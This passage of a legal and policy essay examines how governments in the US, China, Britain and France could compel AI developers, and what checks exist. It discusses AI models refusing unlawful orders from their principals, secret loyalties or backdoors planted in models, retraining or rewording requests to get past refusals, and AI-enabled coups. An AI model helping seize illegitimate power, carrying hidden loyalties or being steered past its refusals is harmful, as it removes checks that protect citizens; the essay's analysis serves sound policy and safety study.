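Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. He thought a President's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject.

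| What Congress has done | The President's power | Example with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act | At its greatest, because he has his own powers and those Congress has given him | Making Anthropic serve the military before other customers, under the Defense Production Act |
| Said nothing | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | Having a model match purchased location records to names, which no federal statute clearly regulates |
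| Forbidden it, openly or by implication | At its weakest, because he has only those powers that Congress cannot take away | Having a model listen to Americans' phone calls without the court orders that surveillance law requires |

A President who seized a model's weights without citing any statute would be in Truman's position. The developer would argue that Congress turned against such seizures when it let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953. The government could answer that letting a power expire does not forbid its use, but it would still need a legal basis for the seizure. If the President relied on the 1948 conscription law instead, and a court agreed that "articles or materials" include weights, his authority would be at its greatest. The developer could then argue only about compensation and constitutional rights.

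Jackson also rejected the idea that commanding the army makes the President commander of the country's industry. His view helps a company resisting a seizure, but it does little for the people the government uses a model on. Once a copy is running on a military network, an order about how to use it is an order to the armed forces, which the President commands. Congress can also make rules for the armed forces, but where it has not, *Youngstown* hardly restrains the President.

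### Why the claim against Trump's order failed

Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* to argue that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave the President the power to issue his order that every federal agency stop using Claude. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this claim but ruled for Anthropic on most of the others.

Anthropic had argued the point only briefly. It cited four procurement statutes to show how Congress regulates exclusion from federal contracts, and mentioned Congress's control of spending. Judge Lin did not think this showed that the President had clearly exceeded whatever power the Constitution gives him over such matters. She also cited *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic had not sued for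 breach of any particular procurement statute.

*Dalton* could matter more in a future seizure. The Court there distinguished *Youngstown* because Truman's lawyers had not relied on a statute. A President who cites even a doubtful statute can therefore argue that the dispute is only about what the statute means. The company then needs some other law that lets it sue, and the usual one, the Administrative Procedure Act, applies to agencies and not to the President.

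Anthropic still stopped the order by suing the agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may not impose a sanction or issue an order that the law does not authorise. The agencies called their removal of Claude "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin disagreed and ruled against the Treasury, the Department of State and six other civilian agencies, because they were carrying out an order that violated Anthropic's rights. She ruled in favour of five others, including NASA, that had taken only interim steps.

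The President was not a party to the case. Likewise, the steel companies had sued Sawyer rather than Truman. Courts usually restrain a President by giving orders to the people who work for him, which assumes that a judge can identify those people and that they will obey the judge.

### Money and statutes

The executive may spend only money that Congress has appropriated, so Congress could refuse to pay for a programme that profiles Americans. Presidents have found ways around such refusals. In 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he had requested for barriers on the Mexican border. He declared a national emergency and took billions more from military budgets. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The Supreme Court let him keep spending the money while opponents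 sued.

Control of spending also works best when Congress wants to stop something expensive. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) said that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000. A congressional committee would probably notice a surveillance programme with 2,000 analysts, because it needs buildings and a large budget, but a programme with 20 could fit inside an existing office.

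Congress can also forbid a use outright, but the President can veto the bill, and Congress must then override the veto for it to become law. Legislators therefore tend to attach such limits to bills he needs, as with the limits on military AI proposed in the draft defence bill for 2027. Limits proposed in a separate bill often fail to pass. In 2024 the House voted to stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers when they would otherwise need a court order to get it, but the Senate never took up the bill.

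Congress has more leverage when a power expires, because the President then needs its votes to renew it. Section 702 has already lapsed, and the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December. Congress could renew either on the condition that the President accepts limits on AI. A lapse can take time to have an effect, though, and surveillance under section 702 is still continuing.

Congress could also use procurement to restrain the executive's use of AI. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, ask whether Congress should have to approve individual AI systems before agencies use them for certain functions. They also ask how far Congress may control those systems' behavior by attaching conditions to their purchase. Members of Congress would then need to judge whether a system was safe and whether it contained a hidden backdoor, and for classified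 systems they would depend on the executive for most of their information.

### Courts and secret programmes

Judges often defer to presidents in emergencies. Rozenshtein's examples include Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the internment of Japanese Americans and the travel bans of Trump's first term. He treats *Youngstown* and the rulings that gave some rights to people detained after the 11 September 2001 attacks as exceptions. He argues that past emergencies were limited because they ended. AI could make a heightened threat permanent by helping foreign attackers find weaknesses in power grids and banks faster than anyone can repair them. He imagines a cyberattack that is over in 48 hours and a government that keeps the network monitoring it set up in response.

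This worry is plausible but unproven, and judicial deference has limits even now. When Rozenshtein gave the lecture in October 2025, he cited the President's emergency tariffs as an example of the power he had in mind. The Supreme Court struck most of them down a few months later. But importers knew what they had paid, whereas people monitored by a secret surveillance programme usually do not know about it, which makes it harder for them to challenge it in court.

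That ignorance can keep a case out of court. To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702 because their work involved talking to people abroad whom the government was likely to watch. Some had begun travelling to meet their contacts in person. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that they had no standing. They could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to do so soon, and the majority regarded the travel costs as self-inflicted. The government had assured the Court that it would tell criminal defendants when it used evidence from the programme, so that they could challenge it. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been telling them.

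The case over bulk phone records went differently because of a leak. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could prove that the government had its records, and it won the 2015 ruling against the programme. Even good evidence of surveillance may not be enough. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, persuaded another appeals court that the agency had plausibly copied some of its internet traffic, but the court dismissed the case in 2021 to protect state secrets.

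AI would add to these difficulties. Rozenshtein borrows the phrase "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks to describe an AI system that nobody can fully explain, inside a programme that outsiders are not allowed to see. Suppose one of the million residents in the profiling example suspects a model has marked her as a possible foreign agent. She probably cannot prove that a file on her exists. Even if she can, the government may claim that a trial would reveal secrets. If a judge does look at the file, the officials who made it may be unable to explain her score.

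A court ruling may also come too late to undo what the executive has done with AI. The government held the steel mills for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and it could then give them back. A model could profile a city's residents in far less time, and officials would still know what they had read even if a court ordered the agency to delete the files.

### The people who carry out orders

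The phone records case depended on an insider who was willing to talk. O'Keefe and his co-authors list other abuses that insiders exposed, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Congress and the courts could respond because a soldier or an employee had reported them.

Officials can also stop an abuse before outsiders hear of it. After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency collect some communications without the usual court orders. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting Attorney General, refused to certify that the programme was lawful, and Bush renewed it without his certification. Comey and several other officials, including the director of the FBI, then prepared to resign, and Bush changed the programme. The public first learned of the programme in December 2005.

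The law supports such people to some extent. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the President, and civil servants have a less clearly defined right to refuse. An official who violates someone's constitutional rights may go to prison, perhaps under a later administration that dislikes the earlier one. A President can weaken this threat by promising pardons, but he cannot pardon state crimes.

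Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, says the federal bureaucracy is hard to govern because nobody can supervise its millions of employees. He argues that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026). He expects AI to remove much of this constraint by acting as the President's proxy throughout the government. For example, the President could have the Department of Homeland Security build a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and writes an enforcement order for each. Officers would follow the orders, and no local official would decide that a case was too trivial to pursue.

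This change is partly good, because an elected President is entitled to have lawful policies carried out, and officials who resist them are not protecting anyone's rights. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that helping presidents carry out their policies has significant benefits, and they disagree among themselves about how much AI the government should use. But the people who obstruct lawful orders work in the same offices as those who would refuse unlawful ones, and replacing them with a model removes both kinds of resistance.

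### Fifty officials and fifty copies

Suppose a President wants an agency to build illegal files on his political opponents, and the job needs 50 officials. Each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and no one's decision affects anyone else's. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 8 per cent. The chance that at least one refuses is therefore about 92 per cent:

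1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Suppose 50 copies of one model do the work instead, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model would refuse the task. The copies have the same weights and get the same instructions, so they all refuse or none does, and the chance of any refusal is 5 per cent. The average number of refusals is two and a half, the same as with 50 people, but people's refusals are spread out, so at least one person nearly always refuses.

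The 5 per cent is invented, and the assumption that officials decide independently is generous, because they talk to each other and take their lead from their superiors. If the 50 officials worked in five offices of ten and everyone followed the head of their office, the chance of at least one refusal would fall to about 23 per cent. But officials can also encourage each other to refuse. Comey's refusal in 2004 carried more weight because others were ready to resign with him.

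A President can also replace people who refuse. If he draws the replacements from the same pool, he has to approach only about 53 people on average to find 50 who will comply. If choosing staff for loyalty reduces each person's chance of refusing to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 50 refuses falls to about 40 per cent. The Supreme Court's recent *Slaughter* decision may make senior officials easier to replace. It concerned the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission and, according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), "arguably endorsed" a view that gives him complete control of the executive branch. But officials who lose their jobs can still slow an order down and expose it. In October 1973 President Nixon's Attorney General resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the deputy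 also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

The calculation also assumes that one refusal is enough to stop the project. This is reasonable if the person who refuses tells a journalist, or holds a password that nobody else has. But if the other officials can cover for those who refuse, the project might fail only when at least ten of the 50 drop out. That happens about once in 6,000 attempts if the officials decide independently, but still 5 per cent of the time if they are copies of one model, because the copies all refuse together.

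Copies of an AI model can be a stronger safeguard than human officials if their shared chance of refusing is high enough. A developer might be able to train a model to refuse clearly illegal orders 95 per cent of the time, which nobody can do with a whole civil service.

Copies of a model do not always give the same answer, especially if someone rewords the request, so an official who is refused can keep asking. If each attempt had a 95 per cent chance of being refused and the attempts were independent, he would have a 92 per cent chance of getting what he wanted at least once in 50 tries. Unlike asking 50 colleagues to break the law, these attempts would create no witnesses unless the system kept a record and somebody outside his control read it.

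### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, particularly those working for the government, should refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for want them. The agents would otherwise remain loyal and carry out lawful instructions. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that will break the law for its user whenever that is advantageous.

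A prison example shows the danger. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. The warden, angry about a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system running the prison does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and in some states the government is immune from such claims. Fear of punishment also restrains a human warden but not the system.

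One proposed remedy is to bar AI agents from sensitive government jobs unless they first pass a test of how reliably they follow the law, much as rules keep people with serious criminal records out of the FBI. Courts could set aside official acts by agents that did not meet the standard. Congress could even require the government to run agents only on chips that block uncertified ones.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from a more extreme danger, that AI could replace many of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a group has always needed to seize power. The system might be openly loyal to a head of state, or a developer might have given it a secret loyalty that ordinary tests miss. They too want government AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want the armed forces to buy systems from several suppliers, and no one person to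 direct enough of these systems to take over the country.

Buying models from several suppliers would restore some of the independence that copies of one model lack. If five models each had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be 23 per cent, the same as for the five offices. But developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the gain would probably be smaller.

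Both proposals depend on who can change the model, since a government that holds the weights can often remove refusals by retraining it. They would still help, because the government would need engineers to do the retraining, and a law against it would give them a clear reason to refuse. But a few dozen engineers would then provide the check on the executive that thousands of officials provide now.

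### The developers' published principles

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes a similar argument. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed many people's help, and says Claude should refuse to give such help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks for it. Helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the constitution rules out in all circumstances.

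However, Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models. The company said that some specialised models do not fully fit it, but did not explain which parts apply to Claude Gov. The protection is therefore least certain in the version that soldiers and intelligence officers use, where it would matter most.

The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, dealt with the subject less directly. They said that the models should never be used for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI presented these principles as covering all deployments, which on its face includes government ones. But the principles are company commitments, and a user cannot tell from them how a particular government model will respond to a particular order.

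The Model Spec also instructed models not to act as enforcers of the law, for example by reporting a user's wrongdoing on their own initiative. This is sensible because models often misinterpret situations. But if a model refuses an illegal order without reporting it, the official has time to find another way to carry it out. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether Congress could require government systems to report some abuses to it automatically. False alarms would then go to a congressional committee rather than the press, though the executive would surely object to software that sends its secrets to Congress.

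### Who judges the law

A model that refuses unlawful orders has to decide which orders are unlawful. Few people would want the model's own opinion to settle whether a President may order a strike. *Law-Following AI* considers having the model predict how a court would rule, so that judges remain the authority. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon.

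But courts never rule on many of the questions that arise inside the executive, as the *Clapper* case shows. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel is the usual authority on those questions, and its opinions bind executive agencies. In 2002 it advised that the Central Intelligence Agency could lawfully waterboard a prisoner, and it later withdrew its main opinion on torture. A model that followed the office's advice would have helped with the waterboarding, and to reject that advice it would have had to overrule the President's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require models to reject the office's advice, since the President has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

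A model could avoid most of this difficulty by refusing only plainly illegal orders, which is roughly what the law requires of soldiers. It would refuse to forge a doctor's note or fire on a peaceful crowd, but would obey when competent lawyers disagreed about whether an order was legal. This is the most workable version of the proposal, but it would do little about the surveillance that worried Amodei, because the agency's lawyers had a respectable argument at almost every step of the profiling example and the model would have gone ahead.

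Existing laws may also be a poor guide for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at enormous speed and scale. Following one stranger through a public street is harmless, for example, but using AI to follow everyone is not. Many crimes also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that idea to a model.

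A model that mistakes a lawful order for an illegal one could also hold up every unit that uses it at once, whereas a soldier who makes the same mistake holds up one task. An enemy who learned which orders the model treats as illegal might try to provoke refusals, for example by making a military target look like a hospital. Using models from several suppliers would help, as would letting a human commander take over a task the model has refused. The commander would then need people to do the work, and they could also refuse.

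The same danger arises if a single judge's ruling changes how every government model reads a statute. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to three trial judges chosen at random from around the country. This would reduce the influence of one eccentric judge but would take longer, and the models would have to follow some interpretation in the meantime.

The government would also object that developers, whom nobody elected, would be writing the rules. *Law-Following AI* answers this well by proposing that models follow the law, because legislatures make it and courts have procedures for resolving disputes about it. The paper accepts that people have reason to distrust values chosen by a few companies, and cites Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse because Google had tried to make its pictures of people more varied.

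In principle, a model that refuses only unlawful orders should also appeal to the Department of War, because it is compatible with a contract for "any lawful use", which Anthropic's two red lines were not. But somebody has to choose which laws the model follows, how sure it must be that an order is unlawful before it refuses, and which examples it learns from. The department can repeat its complaint about a private veto if the developer makes those choices, but leaving them to the department would let the people whom the model is supposed to restrain set its limits.

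Congress could make the choices by statute and have a body outside the department test the models. It would probably have to pass that statute over the objections of a President who expects to use the models.

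## The same claim in China, Britain and the European Union

Anthropic could publicise its dispute with the Department of War, take it to two courts and read the government's reasons there. The law in some other countries forbids a company even to disclose that it has received an order.

### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Article 77 of the National Security Law (2015) also requires companies to give state security agencies "necessary support and assistance", according to WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese companies. Neither article lists what an agency may ask for. If an agency wanted a developer to adapt its model to read intercepted foreign emails, neither article would clearly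 exempt the work.

Lawyers disagree about how far article 7 reaches. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, gave American regulators an opinion by two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun. The lawyers argued that the words "in accordance with the law" limit the duty to requests that another law authorises, that no law lets the state order a manufacturer to plant backdoors, and that the duty does not cover Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that such limits mean little when no independent court will enforce them against the state. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Government of Canada, finds that the law mostly wrote down existing practice but added significant principles.

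The Zhong Lun lawyers may well be right about the text, but Clarke's point matters more to a company deciding whether to refuse. The intelligence law lets a company complain to a higher authority if an agency exceeds its powers. Suing is much harder, because Chinese courts do not hear cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. Under the same law, people who obstruct intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted, and it is unclear from the text whether declining to help counts as obstruction. A developer also needs the state's approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, so officials can press the developer without citing article 7.

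Article 7 covers intelligence work, which is only part of what an army might want from a model. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian resources for general military needs once it has ordered a mobilisation. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused either kind of demand. This is weak evidence that none has, because a company that refused would have to keep the request secret.

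### British notices

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 sets out the state's powers in far more detail. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to help when the police or intelligence agencies bring a warrant. A notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied to its customers' data. The Home Secretary can also give a notice to a company abroad and require changes there.

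The Home Secretary must first consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether the change is technically feasible. She must conclude that the notice is necessary and that its requirements are proportionate to its aim. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve it. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, which usually means checking that her conclusions were lawful and reasonable, and must also take proper care over privacy. If the commissioner refuses, she can ask the head of the commissioners to decide instead.

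A company that objects can send the notice back for review. During the review it does not have to comply, but since Parliament amended the Act in 2024, it may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. A technical board considers feasibility and cost, a commissioner considers proportionality, and both must hear the company's evidence. The Home Secretary can confirm the notice only if the head of the commissioners agrees. The notice expires after two years unless she renews it, and the state must pay something towards the cost.

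The company and its staff may not disclose that the notice exists unless the Home Secretary allows it.

### Apple and the notice it could not discuss

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served such a notice on Apple in January. The notice reportedly required Apple to provide a way to read data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts files in Apple's iCloud storage so that even Apple cannot read them. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* recounts that a few weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and told existing users that they would have to turn it off.

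Apple says it has never built a backdoor. But withdrawing the setting gave the Home Office part of what it wanted, because Apple can read most ordinary iCloud data and hand it over under a warrant. The withdrawal did not affect customers in other countries, whom the order reportedly also covered. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* cites a court filing that described access to the data of iCloud users anywhere in the world.

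Apple took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the judges to conceal the existence of the case and leave the hearing off the public list. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the tribunal called an entirely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step", and on 7 April it made public the names of the parties and the kind of power in dispute.

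The American government also intervened. President Trump said he had told the British they could not do this, and compared it to something "that you hear about with China". On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then his Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor to Americans' data. But the Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed.

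Apple sued again in July 2026, and the Home Office still would not confirm that it had given Apple any notice. In February the Information Commissioner had allowed it to decline to answer the same question in a freedom of information case (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). According to a letter from two members of the US Congress, which the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) summarised, Britain let Apple brief the American Vice President and Attorney General under the secrecy rules but forbade it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

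On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government had not shown that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. The judges then confirmed it themselves, adding the words "as is the case", quoted in The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. They have yet to decide how much of the notice's contents to reveal. According to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*, they expect to hear arguments in the first half of 2027 about whether the notice is lawful, and British users remain without Advanced Data Protection for now.

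According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues that the Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers, that the Home Office did not consult it enough, and that the demand disproportionately interferes with human rights. The European Court of Human Rights gave the last argument some support in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). It ruled against a Russian law that required the messaging service Telegram to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, partly because doing so would weaken security for every user. British courts must take that court's rulings into account but do not always have to follow them.

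The tribunal's judges said in 2025 that they had to accept the Home Secretary's view of a security risk unless it was irrational or legally flawed. She still lost twice on secrecy, so a weak claim can fail even under a deferential test. But 22 months after the first notice, no judge has publicly decided whether the Home Office may make Apple comply. By contrast, Anthropic won its first injunction about three weeks after receiving notice of its designation.

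### Whether a notice could reach an AI developer

The Act does not mention AI, but its definitions are broad. A telecommunications service includes one that helps people create, manage or store communications sent over a network, and a "communication" can be data of any kind, including signals between a person and a thing. A company that runs a chatbot for British users therefore probably provides a telecommunications service, while a developer that only delivers a model for customers to run on their own computers probably does not. No court has publicly ruled on either case.

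If a developer planned to encrypt its users' conversations so that its own staff could not read them, the Home Secretary could order it to keep the ability to decrypt a suspect's conversations for the police. The developer could ask for a review, but it would have to postpone the encryption until the review ended. The regulations exempt telecommunications services with 10,000 users or fewer from most of these duties, but a frontier developer would have too many users to qualify.

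A technical capability notice could not require the developer to build a targeting system for the army, because every requirement in it must help the developer assist with warrants or similar authorisations. It also would not clearly cover an order to retrain a chatbot to draw confessions from suspects, since the regulations mainly concern obtaining and handing over data.

The same part of the Act contains a lesser-known power that is closer to what Hegseth wanted. Through a national security notice, the Home Secretary can order a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take any steps she considers necessary for national security, including providing services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". If Google DeepMind, which is based in London, qualifies as an operator because of its services, she could try to order it to supply a model to GCHQ,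 the signals intelligence agency, without its usual limits on use. She would again need a judicial commissioner's approval, and the company could argue that Parliament intended the power for telephone networks. But the wording favours the government more than the American rules on priority orders do, and the public might never learn of the dispute.

The British government would probably need an emergency to commandeer frontier AI for its armed forces. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to requisition property through emergency regulations, which lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

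### What the EU leaves to its members

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most extensive AI law in any of these places, but it hardly applies to this dispute because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is involved. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. An intelligence agency in Paris or Warsaw could therefore profile a city's residents, or an army could let a model choose targets, without breaching the Act.

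The exclusion depends on how an organisation uses the system. If a police force uses the same model to investigate burglaries, the Act applies, including its ban on using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A developer that also sells its model to ordinary businesses must still meet the Act's requirements for that product.

Other European law may restrict orders to companies more than it restricts what an agency does by itself. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applies when a state makes telecoms companies keep or hand over customers' data, even if the state invokes national security. A developer that received a similar order could rely on that ruling. The ruling would be less useful against an order to supply a model if no customer data was involved, and the AI Act gives the company no right to refuse.

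### French requisition

Each member state decides whether it may compel a developer. France rewrote its requisition rules in its military planning law of August 2023. The government can now requisition "any person, natural or legal", and any goods and services it needs, to deal with a current or foreseeable threat to the country's territory, its institutions, the essential activities of the nation or the protection of the population. The full cabinet decides this by decree, and the measures must be proportionate. A separate provision of the law lets the state put existing defence contracts ahead of a company's other work.

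During a serious threat, the French government could requisition computing capacity from Mistral, a developer in Paris, and probably order it to adapt a model. It might not need to requisition the weights of many Mistral models, because the company has already published them. Mistral could ask France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to suspend or annul the requisition decree, and would have a good argument if another supplier could meet the government's need. The state would owe Mistral compensation.

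The French power is unusual because it covers "any person", so France can requisition the researchers themselves. American researchers could resign rather than carry out an order to their company. The European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour, except for work required in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. No court has considered how the French law would apply to training a model.

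### Silence and exit

The table compares the main power in each system. As far as is publicly known, no authority has yet used these powers to order the handover or retraining of a frontier model.

| | United States | China | Britain | EU (France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order | The President, mostly through the Secretary of Commerce | Intelligence agencies | The Home Secretary, with a judicial commissioner's approval | No EU body; in France, the cabinet |
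| What they may order | Existing products first; unrestricted or retrained models are disputed | "Support" for intelligence work, without a list | Help with warrants; from operators in Britain, also steps for national security | People, goods and services needed against a serious threat |
| Who reviews it | Federal courts | Higher officials; courts hardly at all | Commissioners, then the tribunal | Administrative courts |
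| Whether the company may speak | Yes, except about classified matters | No | Only with the Home Secretary's permission | Usually, except about classified matters |
| Whether it may leave the market | It may stop selling to the government unless an order binds it | A foreign company can; a Chinese one hardly can | Yes, though a review freezes some changes | Yes, but its people and property in France stay within reach |

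Secrecy probably makes the greatest difference to how a dispute unfolds. Under the British rules, Amodei could not have published his refusal of 26 February, and rival companies' employees would not have known to file a brief in his support. Apple's case became public because someone leaked it. Britain, unlike China, has independent judges, but they can help only if the company decides to fight, and it must decide without knowing whether other companies have received the same order.

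A company's ability to leave a country depends less on the law than on where the company is based. Apple could withdraw a feature from Britain because most of its customers live elsewhere and the American government took its side. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the duty to assist gives Beijing little power over them. Mistral could not escape a French requisition so easily, and Anthropic cannot move its researchers and data centres out of American jurisdiction within the three days that Hegseth gave it. A government's claim is therefore strongest against domestic developers, and most countries have none at the frontier. Britain can threaten an American developer with a court order, but the Home Secretary would still not get the model if the developer stopped serving British customers.

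## Moral grounds for refusing a government

A developer that receives a valid order in Britain or France has a legal duty to obey it. Whether it also has a moral duty depends on how far a state's moral authority extends. In February 2026 Anthropic was only threatened with an order. The department had offered it a contract, and a company needs less justification for declining a contract than for disobeying a law. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to compel production, Anthropic would have needed a reason to think the order did not bind it.

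### Two accounts of authority

Philosophers say a state has authority if its orders create duties, so that people ought to obey even when they would have decided differently. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives tax as an example. Citizens already have reason to pay a fair share towards the common good, but they can't easily work out or coordinate the shares. If they do better by following the tax authority than by relying on their own judgement, its orders bind them and replace that judgement.

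On this view, a government can have authority over some people and subjects but not others. The Department of War probably knows better than Anthropic whether a port is worth attacking, so the company should defer to it on that question. But Anthropic may know better how Claude fails, and if so, an order to treat the model as reliable would have little authority. An order to help violate people's rights would have no authority, because the company already has a duty not to help and would act worse by obeying.

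Officials may claim, though, sometimes correctly, that secret evidence justifies the order. For hard cases, Raz advises disobeying only when an order is clearly wrong, since someone who reconsiders every order gains nothing from having an authority. A developer could therefore refuse to help jail the President's opponents, but would have a weaker case for refusing to sort location records the department had bought.

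The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks Raz's test grants authority too easily. He imagines that the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. He serves his own aims best by following their orders, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which is absurd. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) partly defends Raz. It argues that he did set limits on what an authority may command, but calls his statements of those limits reluctant and equivocal.

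Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) bases authority on equality instead. Citizens disagree about justice, and a democratic vote treats them as equals by giving each an equal say. A citizen who disobeys because she lost the vote claims a greater say than everyone else. This is probably the best philosophical argument that an elected government should set the terms.

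The same equality also limits what a democracy may command. If a legislature knowingly violates the core of people's democratic rights, or of their rights to conscience, association, expression and privacy, it no longer treats them as equals, and the duty to obey disappears. Christiano thinks even a small but clear violation is enough, such as a law that stops one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two.

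An order to identify everyone who visits a union hall would probably cross this line. Buying location records is a less clear case, because people disagree about whether it violates privacy. Christiano's argument also barely applies to autonomous weapons, since the people they kill will mostly be foreigners with no vote. An objection to those weapons needs a basis other than democratic equality, such as the duty to spare civilians.

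According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in democratic theories like Christiano's, the authority that comes from equality belongs to the legislature, and the executive has authority only as a means of carrying out the legislature's decisions. Since no legislator voted for Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule, it had a weaker moral claim on Anthropic than a statute would have had.

### Complicity step by step

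If an order has no authority, a company is free to refuse it. To show that the company ought to refuse, its defenders need a further argument about its own part in what the government does:

1. The use would seriously wrong people, or would be reckless because the model makes too many mistakes.
2. Supplying the model would contribute to that use.
3. Nobody may knowingly contribute to such a use without a strong justification.
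4. The company has no such justification.
5. So the company should not supply the model for that use.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin examined the second and third steps in a 2013 book. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of the book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. This definition excludes equal partners in the wrong, who are more than complicit, and people whose conduct could not affect it.

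*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies this account to fertility clinics that push unproven treatments. A doctor there is complicit if she contributes voluntarily and knows, or ought to know, that she is contributing and that the practice is wrong. She need not share the clinic's aims. Her degree of complicity depends on how much she knows, how freely she acts, how central and close her contribution is, whether she can reverse it, and how far she shares those aims.

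Suppose the department uses a model to profile a million residents of a city by matching phones to names. A cloud company that rents it ordinary servers contributes something essential but may know nothing about the project. A developer that hands over a general-purpose model contributes more, because the model does the matching and the developer can't take the copy back. A developer whose engineers adapt the model for this task is more complicit still, because they know what the work is for and contribute more directly to the result.

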